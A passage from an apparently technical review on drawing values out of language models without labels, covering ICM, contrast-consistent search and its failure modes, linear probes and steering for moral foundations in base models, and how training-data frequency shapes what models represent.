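The follow-up also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA experiment. Its consistency check used the correct answers to decide which labels had to match. For example, a question about the largest European city that isn't a capital might come with the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The dataset marks all four as false, so the check required them to get the same label. A model that correctly labelled London false because it is a capital would then also label Saint Petersburg false, even with no information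 about that city. The 90.9% is therefore probably too high for a method that uses no labels. On Alpaca, the check uses only the fact that two opposite preferences cannot both hold.

Increasing the number of training examples from 2,000 to about 30,000 raised accuracy with correct labels by about another 10 percentage points on Alpaca and mathematics. The simple unsupervised methods gained much less or nothing, and sometimes collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues infer that larger training runs probably teach the model something new. On Alpaca, the additional labels might also help the model match its annotators' tastes more closely.

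### The sun poems

Wen and colleagues designed the poem experiment, in which an imagined reader prefers whichever poem mentions the sun, to make ICM fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the pairs, and used tailored prompts and filters to ensure that exactly one poem in each pair contained the word "sun". The prompt asked only which poem was better, and ICM's accuracy was no higher than random guessing. The model represents whether a poem mentions the sun, but asking which poem is better doesn't specify that as the criterion.

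Labels can be 50% accurate without being random. If ICM had sorted the poems perfectly by rhyme, and rhyming poems mentioned the sun half the time, the score would have been the same. The search may well have found a coherent idea of a good poem that differed from this reader's.

A more thorough search would not solve the problem either. Suppose that the model, given 999 pairs labelled by the sun rule, would predict the remaining label with a probability of 0.99, and that the probability would be 0.7 for labels based on literary quality, which is less clear-cut. Over 1,000 pairs, P(D) would then be about −10 for the sun labels and −357 for the quality labels. The sun labels would score much higher, but the search is unlikely to reach them. It starts from eight random labels, which all agree with the sun rule only once in 256 attempts, and the model then chooses each further label by predicting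 which poem is better. A search thorough enough to overcome that start could equally well arrive at "prefers poems without the sun" or "prefers the poem with the longer title", since labels that follow these rules are just as predictable.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work when they do. In this theory, the pretrained model already contains the information that normally comes from labels, in the probabilities it gives to different sets of answers. The paper proves a guarantee for a related method that combines some labelled examples with a preference for coherent answers. The guarantee weakens as the model needs more bits to encode the correct answers. For methods with no new labels, the paper offers a conjecture and a heuristic argument for it.

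Their experiments also suggest that continuing a search can make the answers worse. They let a small Llama model revise its answers to 100 mathematics problems over 40 rounds, each time with its other answers in the prompt. In early trials, the answers sometimes collapsed, which the team attributes to the search settling on coherent but bad ones. They reduced this by making half the samples depend only on the original prompt. In the best version, accuracy rose from 25% to 36% by the last round, but averaged 46% in each run's best round, which could be identified only by knowing the correct answers.

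### The most prominent feature

The main objection to searching for values in this way is older than ICM, and comes from research on truth. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and feeds both to the model. It then trains a linear probe on the model's internal activity, without labels, to give each statement a probability of being true. If these are p⁺ and p⁻, training minimises

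[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to about one, and the second is small if the probe is confident that one of the statements is false. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The reasoning was that truth has this structure and few other features in a language model are likely to. Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

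In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any property that divides questions into two groups, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, can have the same structure as truth. A probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to every question with the property, and the reverse to every other question, has a loss of exactly zero. The formula therefore doesn't favour truth over an arbitrary property, and which one the probe finds depends on what stands out in the model's activity.

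The proof doesn't show whether real probes go wrong in this way, so Farquhar and colleagues tested it. They took film reviews that probes could sort into positive and negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts. In a more natural version, the prompt stated whether a character, Alice, thought the review was positive, and the probes tracked her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third version, Alice always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted those wrong answers while staying accurate on other topics.

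They expect the problem to persist in more advanced methods. To predict text from the internet, a model needs to represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs is consistent in much the same way as the truth. A search for "the right answer" to a moral question could therefore return the views of any group the model can simulate.

The most coherent set of answers can come from a minority. Qiu and colleagues give an invented example in which 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips, and the other 70% never use it. Half of that 70% put mustard on burgers and half use some other sauce. Independently, half put ketchup on chips and half use some other sauce. Mayonnaise is then the least popular choice for each food, but "mayonnaise on both" is the most common combination, with a probability of 0.3 against 0.175 for each of the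 four others. In the same way, a small movement with a strict doctrine could supply a more coherent set of moral judgements than a majority whose members disagree about details.

### Three stress tests and two proposed remedies

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods under less favourable conditions. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it produces labels of similar accuracy with much less compute.

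The first test added rival features. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points when a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random. Extra punctuation usually reduced accuracy by less than five points, and changing the tense by less than two. Most methods sorted statements by politicians and other public figures by political leaning, even when the prompt asked which statements were factually correct. With comments from news sites, most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

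These last results are more discouraging than those from the sun poems. The description of the poetry task left out the wanted feature, which one more sentence could have fixed. Here the prompt named the feature, and the methods still followed a different one. A value may therefore be salient in one set of examples but less salient than another feature in the next, even with the same description.

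The second test used unbalanced data, because most examples may be harmless in real use. The team trained methods on sequences of computer commands, of which 99% or all were safe, then tested how well they ranked safe sequences above malicious ones. No method that learned from this data ranked more than 75% of safe-malicious pairs correctly, where chance is 50%. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers reached 87% on the 70B model but only 67% on the 8B model.

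In the third test, the team mixed mathematics problems with political claims that have no agreed answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics, but all the methods were roughly equally confident about both. According to a summary by Canavan and colleagues, bootstrapping marked every politically liberal answer as correct. The prompt had not told the model whose politics to apply, so the labels probably reflect a default leaning. A user who saw only confident, consistent labels might easily mistake them for a discovery about right and wrong.

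Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither worked reliably. One was to combine many probes, in the hope that some would track the right feature. The other was to add labels from an easy task, such as comparing numbers, to steer the search away from the wrong features. Some combinations of probes avoided the problem with political content, but not the one with sexual explicitness. An earlier method, from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), is meant to remove distracting features from the model's activity before the search. The team also tried it, and it did not change their conclusions.

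### How much the objection matters for values

Wen and colleagues respond to Farquhar and colleagues by pointing out that ICM uses mutual predictability, which CCS lacks. ICM did much better than CCS in their comparison, scoring 68% against 53% on Alpaca. But Alpaca has no planted rival feature, and Shrivastava and colleagues found that a probe based on mutual predictability did about as well as CCS. ICM's score also doesn't penalise a rival that is just as coherent as the wanted value.

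Burns has suggested that only a few features resemble truth, so researchers could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues think there are many. A long list might still be manageable, because by the earlier calculation a few dozen labels can pick one out of a thousand equally likely candidates, even if some of the labels are wrong. The hard part is getting the wanted feature onto the list. This search would use human labels to identify a value, but it would need very few.

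The objection is also weaker for some values than for truth. A probe that tracks what most people believe fails to detect truth, because most people can be wrong. But what most people would call polite is close to the right answer when the task is to recognise a polite reply. The most prominent reading of a word like "harmless" may also be exactly what a developer wants. This is less likely for "fair" or "respectful", which different groups apply differently.

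Human labels have the problem too. An annotator in a hurry may reward a reply for its confident tone, and the reward model will learn to do the same. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether this problem with labels is easier or harder to overcome than the problems of searching without them.

### Interpreting a success

When a model sorts new examples by a value after seeing only its description, it may be sorting by something correlated with the value. Otherwise, it must represent enough of the value to sort those examples, and the description must be enough to pick it out. For example, if the politer reply in a dataset is usually also the longer one, a model that sorts by length will appear to understand politeness. Including pairs in which the ruder reply is longer helps show whether the model is sorting by politeness or length.

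A success also doesn't show how the model behaves when nobody asks it to judge, and the result holds only for the values tested. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) have since applied ICM to moral benchmarks, and *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) extends it to national and political groups.

The answers might also have been in the model's pretraining text, because TruthfulQA and the mathematics problems are public. Wen and colleagues cannot inspect that text for Llama, but they are not very worried, because the base models did poorly when asked directly, the team had changed the format of the questions, and other researchers had found leaked answers in the Qwen models but not in Llama. The data for the Claude assistant was not in its pretraining text.

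The evidence about Qwen comes from reinforcement learning, where the models improved on mathematics benchmarks even when the rewards were random or wrong. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) traced the improvement mainly to memorised problems. On newly generated problems, only correct rewards gave consistent gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found no sign that such training brought out memorised answers in Llama 3.1 8B, and *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found little contamination in that model. This is reassuring about Wen and colleagues' mathematics results, but less so about their TruthfulQA and Alpaca results, which used the 70B model, because larger models generally memorise more.

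Poor performance without examples is also weak evidence that a model has not memorised the answers. Shrivastava and colleagues noticed that the original prompts ended with a stray space, which makes Llama more likely to produce a number. Four examples with random labels raised accuracy by about 10 points on mathematics and 13 on TruthfulQA. A model may therefore fail without examples because the format is unclear, and still produce memorised answers once examples clarify it.

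*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an experiment that leaked benchmark answers into pretraining text, repeating them between 4 and 144 times. The effect grew with the number of repetitions. It faded as training continued, but a small effect was still detectable for answers repeated 144 times.

For a value, a leak would mean that the model's training data included the annotators' verdicts on the replies in the test. Thousands of arguments in that data about what makes advice helpful would not be a leak, because a base model would learn to represent helpfulness from such arguments. The cleanest test would use replies written after the model's training ended, with new human judgements. New examples made from a template are less certain to be free of leaks. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that a template alone cannot guarantee that an example is absent from a huge training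 text.

### Interpreting a failure

A failure has more possible explanations. The description may not point to the value, as with the sun poems, or the search may have found a more prominent feature instead, as with political leaning. The search may also have collapsed, or the prompt may have been badly formatted. It becomes likely that the model does not represent the value only after these explanations are ruled out.

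The easiest check is to rewrite the description of the value. If a more specific description raises accuracy from chance to near-perfect, the model already represented the value and only needed to be told which one was meant. If rewriting doesn't help, a researcher can put a few correctly labelled examples into the prompt, including some where likely alternatives, such as length or political leaning, would give a different label. If accuracy then improves quickly, that again suggests the model already represented the value. If the model still fails, the researcher can train a linear probe on more labels to look for distinctions that the model computes but does not use in its answers. If the probe also fails, across several layers and with plenty of labels, that is reasonable evidence that developers would have to teach the value.

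## What probes find in base models about morality

A probe can find a value even when the model's answers show no sign of it, so probing is the most direct test of whether a model represents that value. Two studies from 2026 probed ten base models for moral concepts and found some in every model. But their probes mostly detect what kind of moral concern a text raises, which is very different from judging an act wrong.

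### How researchers build a probe

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, 2,048 of them in a small model. Researchers record this list, *h*, at the last word or average it over all the words. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b*, but not the language model, until *p* is high for texts with one label, such as "moral", and low for the rest. The weights also define a direction, because *p* rises as the model's activity on a text moves along *w*.

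A difference-in-means direction needs no such training. Researchers average the activity over texts that have a property and subtract the average over texts that lack it:

v = (mean of h with the property) − (mean of h without it)

Researchers take the difference between the average vectors for harmful and harmless texts, scale it to a vector *v* of length 1, and score a new text by *v* · *h*, where *h* is that text's vector. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and harmful acts average (3, 1) while harmless ones average (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), which scales to (1, 0), so a new text's score is its first number. This direction reflects everything that differs between the two groups on average, relevant or not. A trained probe is fitted to separate the labels as well as possible, so it may rely on a faint cue that happens to work.

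### Why high accuracy proves little

A probe with 2,048 weights can fit almost any labelling of 64 texts, including a random one, so only its accuracy on new texts is evidence of what the model represents. Even that accuracy can mislead, because the probe may have learned the task largely on its own. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by replacing the real labels with random ones. If the real task is to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, the control task gives every word a random but fixed tag, so that "dog" might always count as a verb. Nothing in the model's training would lead it to represent these tags, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

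Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, ran this comparison on ELMo, an early language model. On its middle layer, a probe labelled 97.5% of words correctly with the real tags and 91.9% with the random ones. On the lowest layer, the probe was more accurate with the random tags (96.3%) than with the real ones (93.7%), probably because a word's identity is easiest to read there. Accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo represents random tags about as well as grammar.

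They proposed measuring description length instead, using the Alice and Bob setup that Donoway and colleagues later borrowed. Here the language model stays frozen and only the probe learns, so the total number of bits is low if the probe becomes accurate after few examples. On ELMo's middle layer, the real tags required 96,000 bits and the random ones 515,000, about five times as many, although the accuracies had differed by less than six points. Unlike excess description length, this total includes the uncertainty that remains after training.

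*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that pure memorisation is the best way to solve a control task, which makes it a poor imitation of a language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked unselective because it scored 74% on random tags, although other tests of the same probe suggested the opposite.

The word-level version of the random-label check is also hard to apply to moral sentences. Most sentences occur only once, so a probe can't use the random label on one to predict the label on another. Probing an untrained copy of the model is a better check, since any accuracy there cannot come from pretraining. But neither check shows which property the probe has found. If every cruel act in the data is described with a violent verb, a probe for violent verbs will pass both checks.

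### From extractable features to fine-tuning

How easily a probe can extract a feature may also predict how many labels developers need to make a model use it. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested this on tasks with two competing features. The target feature always determined the right label, and a spurious feature usually accompanied it. In one kind of task, the target was whether a sentence's verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was an opening word such as "often". The 2,000 starting examples had both features or neither, so a model could do well by relying on either one. The researchers then added counterexamples, such as ungrammatical sentences that began with "often". They varied the counterexamples' share of the data from 0.1% to 50% and recorded the smallest share at which the model became almost perfect.

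Across 20 datasets, models needed more counterexamples when the target feature was harder to extract than the competing feature. The rank correlation between the target's relative ease of extraction and the share of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. The correlation was weakest for GPT-2, the only one of the three trained purely to predict the next word, as today's base models are. BERT and T5 could learn every target feature when no other feature competed with it.

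The same thing could happen with a value. Suppose the candid answers in a set of preference labels are nearly always short. If the base model extracts length more easily than candour, post-training may mostly teach it to be brief. Developers would then have to add labels on long candid answers and short flattering ones, and the harder candour is to extract, the more of these labels they would need. Lovering and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may not have the desired effect if a feature is still too hard to extract after pretraining.

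They did not show that extractability causes the difference. They also measured description length while training all of the model's weights, so their figures combine what a probe could read from the model with what a little training could add.

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the test with reinforcement learning. They rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively if the prompt contained a target feature and negatively if it didn't. The easiest target needed no counterexamples, and three harder ones needed shares of 1%, 5% and 50%. This extends the pattern to the kind of training developers use to teach values, but only in a small, old model with one rival feature at a time. They also left out runs in which training failed.

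*MultiContrievers* (2024) cites earlier work that found that how easily gender could be extracted from a language model predicted how much gender bias the model showed when linking pronouns to people and classifying biographies. This relation doesn't always hold. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) found that training meant to stop models from relying on certain shortcuts made those shortcuts easier to extract. So a model can represent a feature more clearly while relying on it less.

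### Five moral foundations in fourteen models

Research on moral concepts in language models often borrows its categories from Moral Foundations Theory. This psychological theory holds that moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Liberty was added later. The theory calls care and fairness "individualizing" because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity "binding" because they hold groups together. A rival theory holds that all moral judgement is based on perceived harm.

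*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi et al., 2026) looked for the five original moral foundations in seven base models and their post-trained versions, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each foundation, the researchers used about 200 one-sentence scenes, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. They started with a published set, had a language model write more and had experts review them. About 200 more scenes showed breaches of mere convention. Each foundation's direction was the difference in means between its scenes and the conventional ones.

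The team then scored Reddit posts that people had labelled with a foundation, along with non-moral posts. They had used none of these posts to build the directions. In all seven base models, posts about each foundation scored higher on that foundation's direction than non-moral posts. The paper concludes that the structure emerges in pretraining and that post-training "rewires" it.

The separation was weak, though. The two groups of posts lay between 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations apart, and the bar for calling a foundation separable was low. A randomly chosen moral post had to score higher than a randomly chosen non-moral post 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. In the median base model, the figure was 56% for loyalty and 61% for authority, the foundation that stood out most. These figures somewhat overstate the separation, because the team reported each result at the layer where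 it was strongest, after excluding layers where the moral posts scored lower. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the direction pointed the wrong way in a third of the layers.

This result may understate how strongly base models represent the foundations, because a direction built from one-sentence scenes may fit rambling Reddit posts badly. A probe trained on labelled posts might do much better. The result is best read as evidence that something carries over from the scenes to real writing in every model.

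The models clearly separate some moral foundations, which counts against the idea that they represent morality as a single axis of harm, but they do not cleanly separate all five. Loyalty and authority were only 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations apart in all 14 models, so they nearly coincided. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14, although the theory groups it with care. Sanctity was separate from the other four in 12 models.

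### What post-training changed, and whether models use the directions

The effect of post-training varied by model. It increased the separation of care by 0.35 standard deviations in Llama 3.1 8B and of sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral 7B. In Qwen2.5 7B it reduced the separation of all five foundations, by 0.09 to 0.34, and in Llama 3.1 70B separation barely changed. Each comparison used the layer where the base model did best, which favours the base model, so the increases are more convincing than the decreases. Post-training also made the directions more consistent in the Llama models, where the share of layers pointing the wrong way fell from 33% to 4% in the 8B model and from 25% to 3% in the 70B model.

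A direction that researchers can read may still play no part in what the model writes. To find out, Yu and colleagues steered the models by adding a multiple of a foundation's direction to the activity at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

They then had the model rate the items of a moral questionnaire from 1 to 5. The added amount was at most 20% of the activity's normal size, and it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by no more than 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the ratings for that foundation rose or fell almost linearly with the amount added.

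That count is less impressive than it sounds because, for each combination, the team searched all layers for those where the response rose in a straight line and chose the steepest. The effects were also small in some base models. Based on the paper's slopes, the strongest steering would move the ratings by about 0.08 points in base Llama 3.1 8B and 0.03 in base Mistral 7B, compared with about 0.3 and 0.5 in their post-trained versions. The base Qwen models responded two to four times as strongly as their post-trained versions.

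In a stricter test, the team kept the chosen layer fixed and used new questions. They built a direction from authority to care, steered along it, and checked seven predictions about other measures. For example, steering towards care should raise the ratings for benevolence and lower those for tradition and conformity. All seven predictions came true in three Qwen2.5 base models, and six came true in each of the two Llama base models. Only one held in the base version of Qwen3 30B, and none in that of Mistral 7B. The predictions overlap, because two of the measures are averages that include others on the list. Still, five of the seven base models seem to use some form of a general contrast between care and authority when they answer questions about values.

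### Six probes on the OLMo models

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate linear probe for each of six moral foundations, including liberty. The study mainly used the base models OLMo-2 1B and OLMoE, with OLMo-2 7B included to check the effect of model size. Each foundation had 40 pairs of sentences, and each pair matched a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the pairs from hand-written examples. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs and tested on the other eight.

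The probes were perfect or nearly perfect even at the first layer, where a model has had little chance to combine words into a meaning, so they may rely largely on vocabulary. The test also had only 16 sentences, and a probe that gets them all right could still have a true accuracy of only 79%. For these reasons, Reblitz-Richardson puts more weight on how the probes' directions relate to each other.

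The six moral probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The average would be close to 1 if the model had only a general detector of moral content, so the directions are distinct but partly overlap. Six probes for non-moral properties, such as tense, sentiment and topic, averaged 0.013 when built in the same way. Comparing every non-moral property with one common pool of neutral sentences raised their average to 0.53, so a careless choice of neutral text can easily create a shared direction.

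The shared part might still be emotional intensity. Moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged, and only one of the six comparison probes dealt with sentiment. Reblitz-Richardson notes that a control set of emotional but non-moral sentences is missing.

The moral directions formed early. Developers of OLMo-2 1B published the model at 37 points in the first 36,000 steps of its pretraining, and the probes changed quickly over that period:

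| Training step | Average cosine | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

The first row also serves as a control. The probe does no better than chance on an untrained model, so its later success depends on what the model has learned from text.

The directions did not fall into the two groups that the theory predicts, but the test would have given the theory little support even if they had. There are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so the theory's split had a one-in-ten chance of fitting best by luck. In OLMo-2 1B, the theory's split never ranked higher than fourth. Care and sanctity clustered together more often than any other pair, whereas Yu and colleagues found sanctity isolated in most of their models. The two studies used different texts and methods,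 and they agree only that the foundations are grouped differently in the models than in the theory.

The directions also changed considerably when Reblitz-Richardson recomputed them from 30 scenes in the published set that Yu and colleagues had expanded, which is another reason for caution. The old and new directions for the same foundation had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21, so the two versions of "care" were less alike than different foundations within one dataset. Noise probably explains part of this, since there were only five scenes per foundation, but the probes may also have picked up the style of the sentences in each dataset.

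The other reason is that an algorithm without labels did not recover the foundations when it grouped the moral sentences by how similar OLMo-2 7B's activity was on them. Its groups matched the foundations with a score of at most 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A search without labels tends to find whatever is most prominent, so it would probably miss these foundations.

### From a topic to a verdict

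Detecting that a text concerns harm differs from judging the act wrong. Four invented sentences show how a probe can confuse the two:

| Sentence | Concerns harm? | Would most people call it wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| A man hits a child. | yes | yes |
| A man stops another man from hitting a child. | yes | no |
| A man copies a friend's exam answers. | no | yes |
| A man waters his plants. | no | no |

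If every harmful act in the training data is also wrong, and every harmless act is acceptable, a probe can be perfectly accurate whether it has found harm or wrongness. Telling them apart requires sentences about harmful acts that are acceptable or harmless acts that are wrong. Reblitz-Richardson's pairs of moral and neutral sentences do not separate topic from verdict in this way. The conventional scenes used by Yu and colleagues come a little closer, because they also show people doing something improper. But the labels on both the scenes and the Reddit posts identify only the moral foundation involved, and a post can be about fairness whether it praises or condemns.

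Reblitz-Richardson also studied 300 short dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks the rules by giving a dying patient an unapproved painkiller to spare him hours of agony. A probe trained to separate such dilemmas from neutral sentences had a direction that drew about equally on the two moral foundations in conflict. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as the model representing the tension itself, "not a pre-resolved judgment". But the labels marked only whether a sentence was a dilemma, so the probe was not trained to detect a judgement. The two foundations also accounted for only about 12% of the direction, and the rest could include a judgement.

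A probe of verdicts would need labelled acts on the same subject, some that people condemn and some that they don't. Yu and colleagues collected similar labels when they had 39 people rate how wrong the scenes were, but they used the ratings to compare the machine-written scenes with the originals. They also cite a 2022 study by Schramowski and colleagues, which dealt more directly with right and wrong and found that language models organise moral judgements much as people do.

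Even a probe that predicts moral verdicts accurately might be tracking either what most people condemn or what the narrator condemns. Some of Farquhar and colleagues' probes similarly tracked the opinion of Alice, a character in the prompt. Labeled examples can distinguish the majority's verdict from the narrator's only if they include cases where the two disagree.

A model can represent an act as wrong without preferring that it not happen. Steering can show that the model uses the representation, but this doesn't establish a preference, since a novelist also uses an understanding of cruelty to write a convincing torturer. Reblitz-Richardson found that removing a moral foundation's direction from OLMo-2 7B changed the text it wrote about that foundation, but did not compare this with removing a random direction. Even with that comparison, the result would show only that the model needs the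 concept to write about it, not which way the model leans by default.

### Probing for cultural and personal values

The two studies provide little evidence about cultural values. Both used English text, and Yu and colleagues write that it is unclear how their results carry over to other languages. They also cite survey research in which the relations between the foundations varied between societies. Using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activity into many narrower features, they found only a few features for sanctity in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. These features responded to text about the religious and moral education of Christian children, which may indicate a cultural slant. A probe for sanctity in such a model might fail on text about Hindu or Shinto ideas of purity.

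A test of whether a probe detects a cultural norm could keep the act the same and change the society. For example, each text could describe a guest leaving food on the plate in a named country, with a label for whether a host there would take offence. A probe that detects only food or rudeness in general would fail, because the same act gets different labels. The test should also include countries missing from the probe's training data, since the probe could otherwise memorise a label for each country's name.

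A personal preference poses a different problem, because one reader may not be able to supply enough labels to train a probe with thousands of weights. Often, though, other people can supply them. Anyone can mark which poems mention the sun, so a researcher can establish that a model represents this feature before meeting the reader who cares about it. But if a reader prefers poems that remind her of her grandfather, only she can label them.

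## How often, and how openly, the training text states a value

Probes can show that a base model represents a value, but not why it represents that value rather than another. The simplest explanation is that the more often the pretraining text states or illustrates a value, the more clearly the model represents it. If so, developers could predict which values they need to teach by counting how often each one appears, but only if models represent whatever is frequent in text and people write often about the values they hold. There is good evidence that models represent frequently stated facts, but less evidence that the same is true of values, and people often hold values they rarely write about.

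### Facts that appear together a thousand times

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested the idea on 25 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. They used OLMo 1B, OLMo 7B and GPT-J (6 billion parameters), whose pretraining text is public. For each relation, they counted how often a subject (France) and its object (Paris) occurred in the same stretch of text. For the OLMo models, they searched the actual training batches, about two trillion tokens, so they knew how often a pair had appeared by any given point in training.

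They then measured how simply the model computes each relation. Given "Miles Davis plays the", the model computes a list of numbers, *s*, for Miles Davis in its middle layers, and at the end another list, *o*, from which it predicts "trumpet". Many nonlinear steps lie between the two. For some relations, though, a single linear formula is a good approximation of all those steps:

o ≈ W s + b

Merullo and colleagues estimated the weights *W* and constants *b* from eight examples per relation, and both are the same for every musician. To test the formula, they used it to edit the numbers for Miles Davis so that the model would predict "guitar", the answer for Cat Stevens. The relation's causality score is the share of such edits that worked.

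The score correlated more strongly with how often the subject and object occurred together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59). Relations scored above 0.9 on average once their pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo 1B. In the OLMo models, these thresholds held at all eight points in pretraining that the team examined, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion, so they did not depend on the stage of training.

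A model can know facts that appear in the training text far less often than the threshold. With a few examples in the prompt, OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although star and constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average. The causality score for this relation was 44%, so a linear method would underestimate what the model knows. The same may be true of values. If a value is rare in the training text, a failed linear probe is weaker evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

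### From facts to values

Merullo and colleagues don't apply these thresholds to values, so doing so is an inference. They left out non-factual relations because these are hard to count. For instance, language models associate pilots with men, but "pilot" doesn't lead to the word "man" the way "France" leads to "Paris". Values are even harder to count. The rule against leaving food on the plate may appear as advice in an etiquette guide, a grandmother sighing at leftovers, or a guest forcing down one last dumpling, and these passages may share no distinctive word.

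The closest direct test concerns toxicity, meaning insults, slurs and similar abuse. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained several copies of OLMo 1B on the same clean web text, about 20 billion tokens, and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, in shares from 0 to 25%. They trained linear probes on many parts of each network to separate toxic statements from harmless ones. Adding 25% 4chan text raised the probes' accuracy by only about one percentage point on average, though the gain was clearer among the best probes.

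Text that breaks a norm can help a model represent that norm while making its default behaviour worse. On one set of prompts, a 10% share of 4chan text in the training data raised the toxicity of the base model's writing from 41 to 50 on a scale of 100. But that model was easier to correct. Gentle steering away from toxicity lowered its score to 16, compared with 36 for the model without 4chan text, with almost no difference in how well they predicted ordinary text. Training on preference pairs brought the scores to 27 and 39 respectively. Steering became less effective when the 4chan share rose above about 10%.

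### Whose food and clothes the model writes about

Frequency may matter more for cultural values, because some societies have left far more text than others. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, traced what OLMo 7B writes about 110 cultures back to the model's training documents. They gave the model openings such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", sampled 300 continuations per culture, and extracted the foods. They did the same for clothing, and call each food or garment a symbol.

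A symbol has a memorised association with a culture if the training documents link the two unusually strongly, as with miso soup and Japan. For each culture, the team counted the documents in which the symbol appears close to the culture's name and mentions of other cultures don't outweigh it. They divided this count by the number of all documents containing the symbol. They called the association memorised if the culture's share was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average for the cultures for which the model produced the symbol. An association is diffuse if the model produces the symbol for at least half of all cultures though the documents link it to none of them, as with chicken, rice and jeans.

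Diffuse symbols made up only 4% of the different foods and 11% of the different garments, but 79% of the responses about food and 91% of those about clothing. Memorised symbols made up 4% of the food responses and less than 1% of the clothing responses. The share of memorised foods varied widely by culture, from 42% of the responses for Mexico to none for Trinidad. Only 45 of the 110 cultures had any memorised garments. Cultures that appeared in more documents tended to have more memorised symbols, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing.

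The model also gave the symbols of well-documented cultures to other cultures, for example by dressing Koreans in kimonos. The more documents there were about a culture and the topic, the more often the model used that culture's memorised symbols for other cultures. The Spearman rank correlation between the two was 0.763 for clothing and 0.716 for food.

The results for clothes may not carry over to norms. If they do, a model asked about manners in a little-documented society will usually give a bland answer that would fit anywhere, and sometimes a better-documented neighbour's rule. Both would sound plausible to an outsider. The experiment also measured what the model tends to write, which may fall short of what it represents. A model that puts a Korean neighbour in a kimono might still pick the hanbok if asked which of the two is Korean.

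### What people leave unsaid

How often a value appears in text is also a poor guide to how many people hold it, because people seldom write down what everybody knows. Researchers call this reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) connects it to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, by which speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. For example, few people write that a banana is yellow. The paper compares people's judgements of the typical colours of objects with the colours that text mentions. By most measures, the text matched people's judgements less well for objects with a single typical colour, where the answer is most obvious, than for objects that come in several.

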